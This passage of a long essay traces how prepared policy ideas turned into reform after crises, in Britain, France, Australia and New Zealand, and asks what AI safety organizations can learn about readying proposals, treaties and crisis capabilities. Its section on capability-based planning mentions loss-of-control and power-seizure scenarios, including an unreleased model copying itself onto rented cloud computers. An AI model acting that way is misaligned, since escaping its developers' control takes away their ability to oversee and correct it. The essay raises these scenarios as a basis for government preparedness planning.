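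Plans by officials moved fastest, but officials rarely propose to take power away from their own agencies. Warren, an outsider, designed the bureau that took over consumer protection from the bank regulators, who were unlikely to have designed it themselves.

### France, Australia and New Zealand

Three countries without a movement like the IEA's made a similar turn to the market a few years after Britain, all under left-wing governments. This is evidence against the idea that the IEA's decades of work explain Britain's turn.

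François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, nationalized most of the banks and several of the largest industrial companies, and raised the minimum wage and pensions. Imports surged, and France devalued the franc in October 1981 and June 1982. By March 1983 Mitterrand had to choose between leaving the European system of linked exchange rates and cutting spending. Michel Camdessus, the head of the French Treasury, warned Laurent Fabius, a minister who favored leaving, that the country had almost run out of foreign reserves and that the franc would collapse. Fabius changed his mind, and Mitterrand devalued once more, stayed in the system and accepted cuts. Over the next few years the Socialists dropped most controls on credit and opened the financial markets, although no free-market think tank had influence with Mitterrand.

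Australia's Labor Party won office in March 1983 under Bob Hawke. That December his treasurer, Paul Keating, floated the currency and scrapped most exchange controls, against the advice of the head of the Treasury. Foreign banks came in from 1985 and tariffs fell from 1988. Australia had small free-market think tanks, including the Centre for Independent Studies, but the closest thing to a plan was an official inquiry's report on the financial system. The previous conservative government had commissioned the report and received it in 1981, but carried out little of it. Unlike Thatcher, who fought the unions, Hawke made his reforms with their agreement, and they accepted wage restraint in return for better public benefits.

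New Zealand's reforms went furthest. The Labour Party won a snap election there in July 1984 during a run on the currency. *Opening the books*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, lists the changes that followed under the finance minister, Roger Douglas, which people called "Rogernomics". The government introduced a tax on goods and services, ended import and currency controls, removed subsidies for farmers and manufacturers, and turned government departments into state-owned companies, some of which it later sold.

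The plan came from civil servants at the New Zealand Treasury, who prepared the briefing *Economic Management* (1984) before the election for whoever won it. The Treasury called the economy's performance one of the most lackluster in the developed world and forecast that the external deficit would rise from 4.2% of national income to 7.2% within a year. In 1986 Douglas released the briefing that officials had given his conservative predecessor, Robert Muldoon, after the 1981 election. Douglas thought it contained essentially the same advice, according to Louissor's *Treasury warned*. Muldoon, who was both prime minister and finance minister, froze wages and prices instead.

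Goldfinch's *Remaking New Zealand and Australian Economic Policy* draws on interviews with more than 180 policymakers in the two countries. His earlier article, *Remaking New Zealand's economic policy* (1998), attributes the New Zealand reforms to a small group of people in key institutional positions, who drew largely on American academic economics, including the Chicago school. Johan Christensen argues in *New Zealand* (2017) that the Treasury had been hiring more economists, which prepared it to embrace such ideas by the early 1980s. The New Zealand Centre for Independent Studies, a market-liberal think tank, published a book on the reforms, Walker's *Rogernomics*. But Douglas wrote one of its chapters and its chronology ends in 1988, so it is more a record of the reforms than a source of them.

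These cases weaken the claim that think tanks caused the change, but not the claim that prepared ideas did. New Zealand had a long, detailed document ready on election day. Fink describes a chain from universities to think tanks to activists, but a finance ministry can shorten it by hiring the economists directly. New Zealand was the best prepared of the three countries and also went furthest with its reforms, but its constitution may explain this as much as its preparation does. One party controlled its single-chamber parliament, so a determined cabinet could pass almost anything.

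The British government elected in 1979 would probably have moved some way towards markets even if Fisher had never founded the IEA. Oil shocks, inflation and mobile capital were making the old policies unworkable in all four countries. The IEA more plausibly influenced particular points, such as the formula Littlechild devised for privatized monopolies, than the general direction of policy. An IEA supporter could reply that Britain moved first and the others copied it, so their reforms don't show what would have happened without the institute. That is possible for Australia and New Zealand, where officials followed British policy closely, but much less convincing for France, which acted because it was running out of money.

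### What usually happens after a crisis

The evidence for Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is mixed. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) compared countries that had been through extreme trouble with countries whose trouble was only moderate. Countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price of dollars. A return to normal alone would have brought the worst cases back towards the others but not past them. The paper found no similar pattern after large budget deficits, large external deficits or shrinking output. The paper measured how economies performed afterwards, which is only indirect evidence that governments reformed.

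Other studies have also linked crises to reform. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes cite work by Michael Bruno and Easterly which found that privatization and more open trade tended to follow very high inflation. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent used data from over 100 countries between 1950 and 2000 and concluded in *Crises, What Crises?* that political crises did more than economic ones to bring about trade and labor reforms.

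The most thorough test had the opposite result. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) matched 306 financial crises with seven indexes of market reform in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Each index runs from 0 for heavy state control to 1 for a free market. The paper compared each country with itself over time, after removing worldwide trends such as the general move to markets in the 1990s, much as Ash and colleagues did with judges. In the table, β is the change that remains in the year of a crisis and the four years after it.

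| Index | β in democracies | β in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Trade | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Foreign payments for goods and services | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecoms and electricity | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital | −0.028 | −0.080* |

Only the starred figures differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain. In democracies, the margins of error allow an average gain of at most about 0.04 on any index. Autocracies became less market-friendly after a crisis. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that dictators who fear losing power protect the businesses that support them. They also checked whether reform was already slowing before the crises and found that it mostly was not. Chile, which critics and admirers both cite, moved in the opposite direction from the usual autocracy.

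Their definition of a crisis is broad, though. It includes any year with inflation of 20% or more, and 56% of the yearly observations fall within five years of a crisis. Friedman surely had something rarer in mind. The findings may also be compatible with those of Easterly and Drazen. Extreme inflation makes a government stop printing money, because people abandon the currency and printing no longer funds its spending, but it doesn't make the government deregulate banks.

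An average of zero could also hide large changes in opposite directions, which would fit Friedman's view that the direction depends on the ideas available. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) came closest to testing this by counting large financial reforms in either direction. Such reforms happen in about 4% of ordinary years. The estimates for the years after a crisis were too noisy to show whether large reforms become more common, and a sizable increase remains possible after currency and inflation crises.

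Mian and colleagues were more certain about politics. Within a country, the government's share of the vote was over 6 percentage points lower in the five years after a banking crisis than in the five years before, from an average of 56%, and the opposition's share was 8 points higher. These figures count whichever government held office at the time, including newly elected ones, so the drop was not just voters punishing whoever had been in charge. Parliaments also split into more parties. Mian and colleagues suspect that weak governments then pass weak reforms, but describe their evidence for this as less clear-cut.

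The same pattern appears over a longer period. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties raised their vote by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. The far left did not gain to the same extent. A summary by the same researchers, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), adds that strikes, riots and demonstrations more than doubled, and that most of the political effects had faded after ten years. Ordinary recessions and deep slumps without a banking crisis had little or no such effect.

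In Kingdon's terms, a financial crisis gives a reformer a problem everybody can see and a parliament less able to act on it. Obama had large majorities in Congress for only two years after the 2008 election. None of these economists recorded whether anybody had a proposal ready, so their data can't show whether preparation made a difference.

Research on disasters gets a little closer to showing whether prepared ideas cause change. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued about a law on oil spills for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and public anger at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 changed less, because there was little visible damage and the two sides on nuclear power were already entrenched.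 In a later book, Birkland counts existing policy ideas among the conditions for change.

Birkland is less optimistic about how people use those ideas. *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* describes five common responses to a disaster, only one of which is a careful investigation that leads to changes based on its findings. His example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. His example of changing policy without learning anything is the Patriot Act. Interested groups present their old goals as the lessons of the disaster, which fairly describes what Friedman told people to do.

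Even an enormous crisis can also lead to little lasting change. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, compared the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. In 2008 governments could work through central banks and the G20, and the new banking rules lasted. COVID-19 has killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments built hardly any lasting institutions for the next pandemic. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create them from nothing. Three cases with known outcomes can't prove that, but the bank rescue fits the conclusion because it relied on emergency powers from the 1930s.

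### Ideas, interests, pressure and copying

Britain's abolition of exchange controls shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Winder had supplied the idea, banks in the City of London had an interest in investing abroad, and the oil-driven rise of the pound added economic pressure. Britain may also have been copying the United States, which had dropped its main capital controls in 1974. Australia, New Zealand and France later dropped theirs too. All four explanations predict Howe's decision, so we can't use it to work out which is right.

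Economic pressure, interests and ideas are easier to tell apart in unusual cases. France in 1983 is strong evidence for economic pressure, since the politicians who gave in to it had campaigned against the policies it required. Vouchers are evidence for interests, or at least for votes. The best evidence for ideas may be the longer prison sentences that judges gave after attending Manne's courses, because no company had paid for longer sentences and no lobby had asked for them.

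The political scientist Mark Blyth objects to treating ideas and interests as rival explanations. In *Great Transformations* (2002), a study of the United States and Sweden in the 1930s and the 1970s, he argues that people in a deep crisis don't know what their interests are. A car worker who wanted to keep his job in 1975 might have supported higher wages, lower wages, import controls or a smaller budget deficit, depending on what he thought had caused the trouble, and the experts disagreed about the cause. In Blyth's account, an idea gives people a diagnosis. Groups that accept the same diagnosis can then form a coalition, blame existing institutions for the crisis and use the idea to design new ones. New institutions that last do so partly because people go on believing the diagnosis.

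On this account, a prepared proposal comes into play late, after someone has won the argument about what went wrong. Britain's strikes of 1979 had at least two possible explanations. Unions might have become too powerful, or workers might have lost patience after years in which the government held down their pay while prices rose. Thatcher's party convinced voters of the first explanation, which made laws restricting unions the natural remedy. Those laws would not have addressed the workers' grievance over pay.

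Blyth's *Austerity* (2013) makes a similar argument about Europe after 2008. Ireland's public debt rose from about 25% of national income in 2007 to about 120% in 2012, after the government rescued the banks and tax revenue collapsed. Politicians across Europe nevertheless blamed the crisis on government overspending and cut spending.

This is the most persuasive case for Hayek's kind of think tank, which spends decades on general arguments. But Blyth probably exaggerates how unsure people are of their interests in a crisis, since bankers in September 2008 had a very clear idea of theirs. He also shows that business groups in both countries spent heavily in the 1970s to spread the ideas that won, so his own evidence doesn't separate the effect of ideas from the effect of money. And once everyone knows which diagnosis won, it is easy to write an account in which that diagnosis explains the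 outcome.

### The groups nobody remembers

Suppose 400 groups each spend ten years preparing a proposal, and 20 of the proposals become law after a crisis comes and a friendly minister takes office. Historians write about those 20, and in each they find a farsighted founder, a paper written long before the crisis and a lunch with the right minister. The other 380 groups had founders, papers and lunches too, so the historians are wrong to conclude from the successes alone that preparation works.

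In a hypothetical example, 400 groups prepare proposals and 20 of them see their proposals become law, while supporters of another 400 causes never work out a proposal. If 20 of those unprepared causes also become law, because officials draft whatever the minister needs, then preparation made no difference. If only 5 do, preparation raised the chance of success from 1.25% to 5%, though 19 out of 20 prepared groups still failed. The histories of the 20 famous successes would read the same in either case.

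Few real numbers of this kind exist. A 2020 University of Pennsylvania count listed more than 11,000 think tanks worldwide, and serious histories cover perhaps a few dozen of them. Friends of the think tanks wrote some of those histories, and organizations like Heritage measure their own success.

One way around the problem is to compare two attempts at the same proposal. In Britain, a proposal for private prisons failed in 1984 and succeeded a few years later. New Zealand's Treasury gave much the same advice in 1981 and 1984. Congress refused wiretap powers in 1996 and granted them in broader form in 2001. The politics changed between attempts but the proposals barely did, so these pairs are good evidence that timing and the people in power matter. They can't show the value of preparation, because the proposals were prepared before both attempts.

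To judge whether preparation caused the change, one has to compare prepared and unprepared proposals from the same period. In 2009 and 2010, Congress approved Warren's agency, while nobody had a law ready to tie aid to unemployment. That contrast suggests preparation helped, but it wasn't enough on its own, since the bill to let judges reduce mortgages was also ready and failed in the Senate.

American state legislatures provide many more cases. Groups such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, in which companies and mostly Republican legislators work together, write model bills for any state to use. Because the wording is public, researchers can search for copies, including those that never became law. In 2019 journalists at *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied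 almost entirely from model texts, and that more than 2,100 had become law. That is about one in five, a far higher rate than in the invented example, but only because the count leaves out model bills that no legislator agreed to sponsor. The journalists couldn't say how many of the 2,100 laws would have passed anyway in different words.

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who also searched for copied text, found in 2014 that the council's bills did best in states whose legislators had little staff and little time. Legislators with no one to draft a bill will take one that is already written. The Treasury in 2008 and the Justice Department in 2001 had plenty of lawyers and mostly used their own drafts.

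## How far the strategy suits AI safety organizations, and whether decades of preparation can be compressed

Many people who run AI safety organizations expect the most important decisions about AI to be made within ten years, and some expect them within two or three. It took 24 years for the IEA to see the end of exchange controls. Its methods are useful to AI safety organizations only if much of that time was spent waiting rather than working, or if these organizations can do the work much faster.

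### The case for copying it

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* tries to explain why congressional staff will meet almost anyone, and many officials seem to agree with advocates in principle, yet nothing happens after the meetings. It argues that officials have more to do than they can manage and are waiting for an event that will bring the subject up anyway. Advocates tend to conclude instead that they met the wrong people or that lobbyists undid their work. An advocate who asks officials to push a radical policy before such an event seems not to understand their job. They will stay friendly, but they won't take the next proposal seriously.

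The essay therefore recommends publishing predictions of crises that could surprise officials in the next few years, along with matching policy proposals. When one of the crises arrives, the group can show that it saw the problem coming and that its policy would have helped. This works best if both claims are true. One reader commented that officials in a crisis should expect many such proposals, from groups that vary widely in honesty and in skill at prediction. A dated forecast is one of the few things that could help officials tell these groups apart.

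Market liberals went from outcasts to the mainstream of economics in about forty years, which Vaughan considers quick for an intellectual movement. They built up their standing slowly but kept alternatives ready in case events called for them, a method Vaughan calls "vigilant patience". Vaughan also thinks effective altruists could learn from Hayek's willingness to describe a utopia, but warns that little restrained the faith in markets once socialism had lost the argument, which may have contributed to the crash of 2008. The patience is the hardest part of this strategy to copy for anyone with a ten-year horizon.

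Whittlestone proposes a more modest version in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. She works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and wrote it after the Paris AI summit of early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She wants some groups to draft rules that have no chance today, in case an incident changes the mood, while others try to raise interest or look for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power and water systems. This is probably the soundest form of the argument, because some of the work is useful even if no crisis comes.

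### Treaty texts ready in advance

The same approach might work for international agreements. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House report that compared past crises, argues that a binding AI treaty is close to impossible at present. The United States has no incentive to restrain its own AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. A crisis might change both positions, but it would leave no time to negotiate from scratch, so the report recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements.

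States would settle the core of such an agreement beforehand, including its scope, its main obligations and, in general terms, how to check compliance. The rest would be divided into modules that they could adopt separately. After a biological attack that used AI, for example, governments could adopt the module on reporting such threats and leave military AI for later. They would use existing enforcement bodies as far as possible. They would also agree on red lines, which are levels or types of risk that none of them accepts, and crossing one would trigger a specific response. Some of this needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks that AI causes.

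The report's precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments wanted it, which is good evidence that a draft can still be useful long after it is written. It is weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement. The amendment also changed an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which had working institutions and which every country had joined. An AI treaty would start without existing members or institutions.

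Wilkinson and colleagues also say that a crisis is most likely to produce a lasting agreement when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and it occurs in an area where experts have standing and governments already coordinate. An AI incident could easily meet none of these conditions. The government websites that OpenAI's models reached in 2026 were American and Australian, so China had no harm of its own to respond to.

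A think tank can write a treaty, as researchers did for superintelligence in 2025, but the Chatham House plan depends on agreement on the core, which diplomats have to reach. The Kigali talks included informal sessions where diplomats could try out positions without committing their governments, and the report suggests that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI could serve the same purpose.

### Proposals without champions

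Some advocates call a proposal "orphaned" when researchers have published it but nobody is taking it to the people who could adopt it. In 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later, apparently nobody had written a clause that a company could put in its charter. The idea of protecting safety talks between AI companies from antitrust law goes back at least to 2021, but by 2025 nobody seems to have drafted a letter for the Justice Department to sign. Drafting these documents raises questions that researchers can skip in a paper, such as which department would run a new office and whether that department wants it.

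*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, the forum post that described the release of Claude Fable 5 as a brief opening, goes further and argues that the field already has enough ideas. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. In 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, and wants funders to judge AI governance work by how many minds it changes.

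The author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Some of the evidence is also weak. The post reports that less than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation explicitly mention existential risk, but a keyword search misses people who describe the same danger in different terms. Still, the main point fits the history of successful proposals, which mostly had a supporter in office.

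gabsherm reaches a similar view about Congress: "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing." Members of Congress take their cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, so the groups that have known those staff for years get the first calls in a crisis. gabsherm also wants groups to circulate an accurate description of the problem in advance, because otherwise industry will describe it for them.

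Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, also from after the Paris summit, is the bleakest assessment, and it describes problems that a finished bill doesn't fix. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and safety advocates could explain it and attach their own policies to the explanation. Since then, politicians have come to think they understand it, and a quick search shows them which side each expert took on SB 1047. Leicht thought the movement also lacked the usual ways of moving politicians. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher, neither party had made the subject its own, and the proposals cost too much to pass quietly with votes from both sides.

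Leicht also warned safety groups against taking easy wins in state legislatures, because opponents would blame them for every unpopular clause. California's law on independent assessors has since become the best result the groups can point to, which counts against the warning. It's too early, though, to know whether the law will provoke opposition.

The events of September 2026 support the view that there was too little political will. But more advocates might not have created it, because a think tank briefing was unlikely to change the minds of the president or the Speaker of the House.

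### Which parts of incubation can be hurried

George Winder's paper on sterling came out 24 years before exchange controls ended, but it perhaps took him only a few months to write. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the old policy to fail and for a minister who agreed with him. To see what an AI safety organization could do faster, it helps to separate the work from the waiting and then divide the work into parts.

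Working out a policy idea can go quickly when another field has tried something similar. Rules for independent auditors, for example, borrow from finance, where people have long known how auditors can fail. The work goes slowly when the idea depends on facts that nobody has. A law that forbids releasing a model above a certain level of danger needs a reliable test for that level, which hiring more lawyers won't produce.

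**Drafting** takes months at most. The Solarium Commission's staff wrote legislative text for more than fifty proposals in under a year.

**Winning expert agreement** took the IEA a long time, and according to Graham Mather's survey it never won over most academic economists. AI safety has one advantage, which is that its predictions can be tested sooner. Economists could argue about monetarism for decades because each test of it took years, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a prediction about the next models can come true or fail within a year. However, Leicht's point about SB 1047 applies to experts too. People who have taken sides in public change their minds slowly, whatever the evidence.

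How quickly an organization can **place people** in government depends on whom it recruits. Henry Manne got quick results by teaching sitting judges, and Heritage found staff for an administration in about a year. An AI safety organization in a hurry should therefore look for experienced officials who are willing to learn about AI, and spend less on teaching government to recent graduates who know about AI. But an official's usefulness depends on elections, which no organization can bring forward.

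**Earning trust** is the hardest part to hurry. A legislative aide trusts a group after its numbers have held up several times, including at least once when the truth was inconvenient for the group, and the group has to wait for those occasions to arise. It can gain trust sooner by hiring someone who already has it, or by making its readers co-authors, as the Solarium Commission did with members of Congress. It can also lose trust quickly. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* advises dropping any pitch that doesn't quite fit the event, because one overreach can make a group look like cranks.

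Some of these parts can overlap. A group can send out its first draft while its experts are still arguing over details, which will improve the draft. But it has to produce something officials can judge before it can earn their trust.

### Whether drafting is still the slow part

AI can now write first drafts very quickly. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft rule shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days, a process that often takes months or years. "We want good enough," he said. In a demonstration to staff, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one person there recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the regulations.

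*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August congressional staff were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the House lawyers who turn members' proposals into legal text said repairing these drafts took longer than writing them. Outside advocacy groups also use chatbots to write bills, according to Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). Repairs take so long because a bill mostly changes other laws, section by section, and a wrong reference can alter what the bill does without making any sentence look odd.

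Researchers have found similar weaknesses in policy analysis. For the RAND study *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues asked models to sort claims about research reports into six categories of truthfulness. The models were right 48% to 54% of the time. That is far better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing if the categories were equally common, but too low for a legislator to rely on. In tests for *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), six models scored the European Union's law on large technology platforms for its contribution to several goals. Their scores ranged from 0 to 28 for safety and security, and from 29 to 60 for civil and human rights, so a think tank's assessment of the law would depend on which model it used.

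Most of these tests used models that companies have since improved on, so the error rates will probably fall. Weak ideas may be a longer-lasting problem. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 papers from leading journals and traces the gap in quality mainly to the ideas. But most think tank papers would also fall short of the standard of leading journals.

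Think tanks had not changed much by spring 2026. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, published that May, drew on a survey of analysts at British think tanks and eight interviews. The analysts used AI for menial tasks and for publicizing their work, while people still came up with the ideas and wrote the policies. They worried most that careless use would lower the quality of their proposals. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha write in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) that drafting is perhaps what the models do best in policymaking. They want policymakers to check every output against original sources and to name a person responsible for each decision.

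Model bills used to do best with legislators who had nobody to draft for them, but any legislator can now get a rough draft in an evening. A group therefore gains less than it used to from having a text ready, and more from having one that competent lawyers have checked, along with someone who can explain individual clauses over the phone.

### The chance of being ready in time

Simple arithmetic shows how much speed matters. Suppose policy windows open at random, at an average rate of r a year. A group thinks that policy can still make a difference for H more years, and it needs T years to prepare. It will then be ready for the last H − T years. To find the chance that a window opens in that period, divide the period into very short intervals, each with a tiny chance of an opening. Multiplying together the chances that each interval passes without one gives e^(−r(H−T)). The chance of at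 least one opening after the work is ready is therefore:

P = 1 − e^(−r(H−T)), or zero if T is longer than H

The table assumes one opening every two years on average, so r = 0.5. That is roughly the recent pace if ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the alarm of September 2026 both count as openings.

| Preparation time | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 30-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 99% | Over 99% |
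| 3 years | 63% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 24 years | 0% | 0% | 95% |

If crises arrive at random, once every two years on average, cutting preparation from three years to one raises the chance that a crisis occurs after the proposal is ready by 23 percentage points over a five-year horizon, but by only 2 points over a ten-year one. So an organization that expects a very short AI timeline should prepare quickly, while one with a ten-year horizon can spend two more years getting its proposal right.

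Few people know their horizon, though. Someone who thinks five years and thirty years are equally likely should give a 24-year project about a 48% chance of being ready for an opening, the average of 0% for the shorter horizon and 95% for the longer one. This is a reason to keep some slow work going, such as training students, even if most of the money goes to faster projects.

The formula treats a group as either ready or not, and counts every opening as a success. Most proposals fail even when a window opens, though their chances improve as officials come to trust the people behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that a new group's proposal succeeds in 10% of openings, and in 25% after the group has spent three years getting to know officials. The formula still works if r is the rate of successful openings, which is 0.05 a year at first and 0.125 after three years.

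Over a five-year horizon, a group that finishes its bill in one year and then waits has four years at the lower rate, for an 18% chance of success. A group that spends three years building relationships and finishes its bill only at the end of them has two years at the higher rate, for a 22% chance. A group that finishes its bill in one year and keeps building relationships until the third has two years at each rate, for a chance of about 30%. In this example, trust is worth more than an early start, but the best plan is to finish a usable bill early and keep building trust while waiting.

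The formula omits several other factors. Some windows, such as the annual defense bill, open on known dates. Windows also affect one another. If Congress passes a weak AI law after one crisis, legislators may think they have dealt with the subject and ignore the next one. The rate at which windows open could also rise as AI becomes more powerful and its accidents more serious, which would favor groups that become ready late over groups that ran out of money early.

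### How AI differs from economic policy

AI proposals go out of date faster than economic ones. The argument against exchange controls was much the same in 1955 and 1979, while SB 1047's cost threshold looked doubtful within months of the bill's veto. An AI safety organization with ten bills ready therefore has to revise all ten every year, which is a lot of work. It would probably do better to keep two or three and let an agency set the numbers, as Winter and Bullock advised.

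AI companies also have their own plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have both drafted federal AI laws, whereas British Leyland never sent ministers a detailed scheme for its own regulation. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, and a growing number of company policy teams. In a crisis, a minister or senator who asks for ideas will hear from the companies the same day, and their staff can plausibly claim to know the technology best.

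That claim is often true, which is a further problem for AI safety organizations. The writers Harris and Seldon published could read the same official statistics as the Treasury. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments can't respond together to a threat they can't see. They propose giving the AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, so that an official body has both the knowledge and the authority. Independent evaluators with access inside the companies would also help, though a company that grants access can usually limit it.

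The most serious difference is that a late response to an AI crisis may be useless. Britain had several years of high inflation before it changed course, and it could still reform then. Leicht observes that the harm from many dangers grows until it changes the politics and governments act. Support for nuclear power, for example, fell after Three Mile Island. AI might go well until the first serious accident, and that accident might be a catastrophe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that society would have much less time to adapt if AI sped up its own development. It recommends that governments write emergency response plans beforehand for job losses, international instability and loss of control.

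Some crises may also pass unrecognized. A reader of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* imagined a company releasing a model as an ordinary product even though tests had shown it to be dangerous. There would be no visible disaster, such as a flood or market crash, to prompt a senator to look for prepared policy proposals.

These differences weaken the case for relying on a crisis, but not the case for having proposals ready, because a government that acts early will need them too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) looks back at the early internet and warns that the opportunity to set up good rules may not last. It also notes that courts apply older laws where no new one exists. Customers who sued over the slowdown in September 2026 asked a judge to apply antitrust law.

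### Preparing without guessing the crisis

Friedman's strategy requires a group to guess what the crisis will be about. In the case of the Patriot Act, the best-prepared proposals addressed a different problem from the one the crisis raised. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from defense planning that depends much less on guessing correctly. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Britain's risk register had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations made no allowance for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. In capability-based planning, a government instead considers a wide range of scenarios and works out what it would have to be able to do in each.

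The pilot study's library of 28 scenarios covers four kinds of danger: losing control of AI, using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, the team chose three features with two possible values, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team then looked for scenarios across all eight combinations. This guards against a collection that reflects only what people fear most at the time. For example, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States drew up in the 2000s involved terrorism.

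A capability is an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Take a case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody has to detect it, one agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off. The team listed 65 capabilities of this kind. For each one in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

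- Does the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. A government can apply its own rule to the finished ratings. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least moderately and doesn't cause severe side effects. A capability that meets both conditions in 21 of the 28 scenarios scores 75%. A more fearful government might count only the worst scenarios, and only capabilities that have no substitute.

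Raters have covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13 in time, which is the paper's strongest argument for preparing early. Most of the ranking rules put the same two capabilities near the top: mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result holds up, a government could start preparing before its officials agree on which danger is most likely. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, mobilizing institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, and containing models in use came first with 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a single gap could defeat it. Biological attacks and cyberattacks looked more manageable, because existing agencies could do part of the work.

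Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings. The team rated the capabilities itself, each at most twice, and a full set of ratings would require every rater to assess 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations. Coordination may also rank high just because it is general. Almost any disaster requires agencies to work together, while few require cutting off computing power, so counting scenarios favors broad capabilities over narrow ones. The method identifies what a government should have ready, but not when to pay for it or how to persuade a minister who isn't interested.

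Even so, it suggests a better use of an AI safety organization's time than writing a bill for each imagined disaster. Two of the paper's recommendations cost little and can be carried out before a crisis. Governments should name a lead agency for each kind of emergency, and they should check which people in AI companies, suppliers and allied governments would take part in a response. Much of this could be done without new laws, and neither step depends on a training-cost threshold that will be wrong next year. The British government assessed 23 of its emergency capabilities in 2026, but the paper found no body responsible for working out which ones AI requires across departments, so a British think tank could propose one now.
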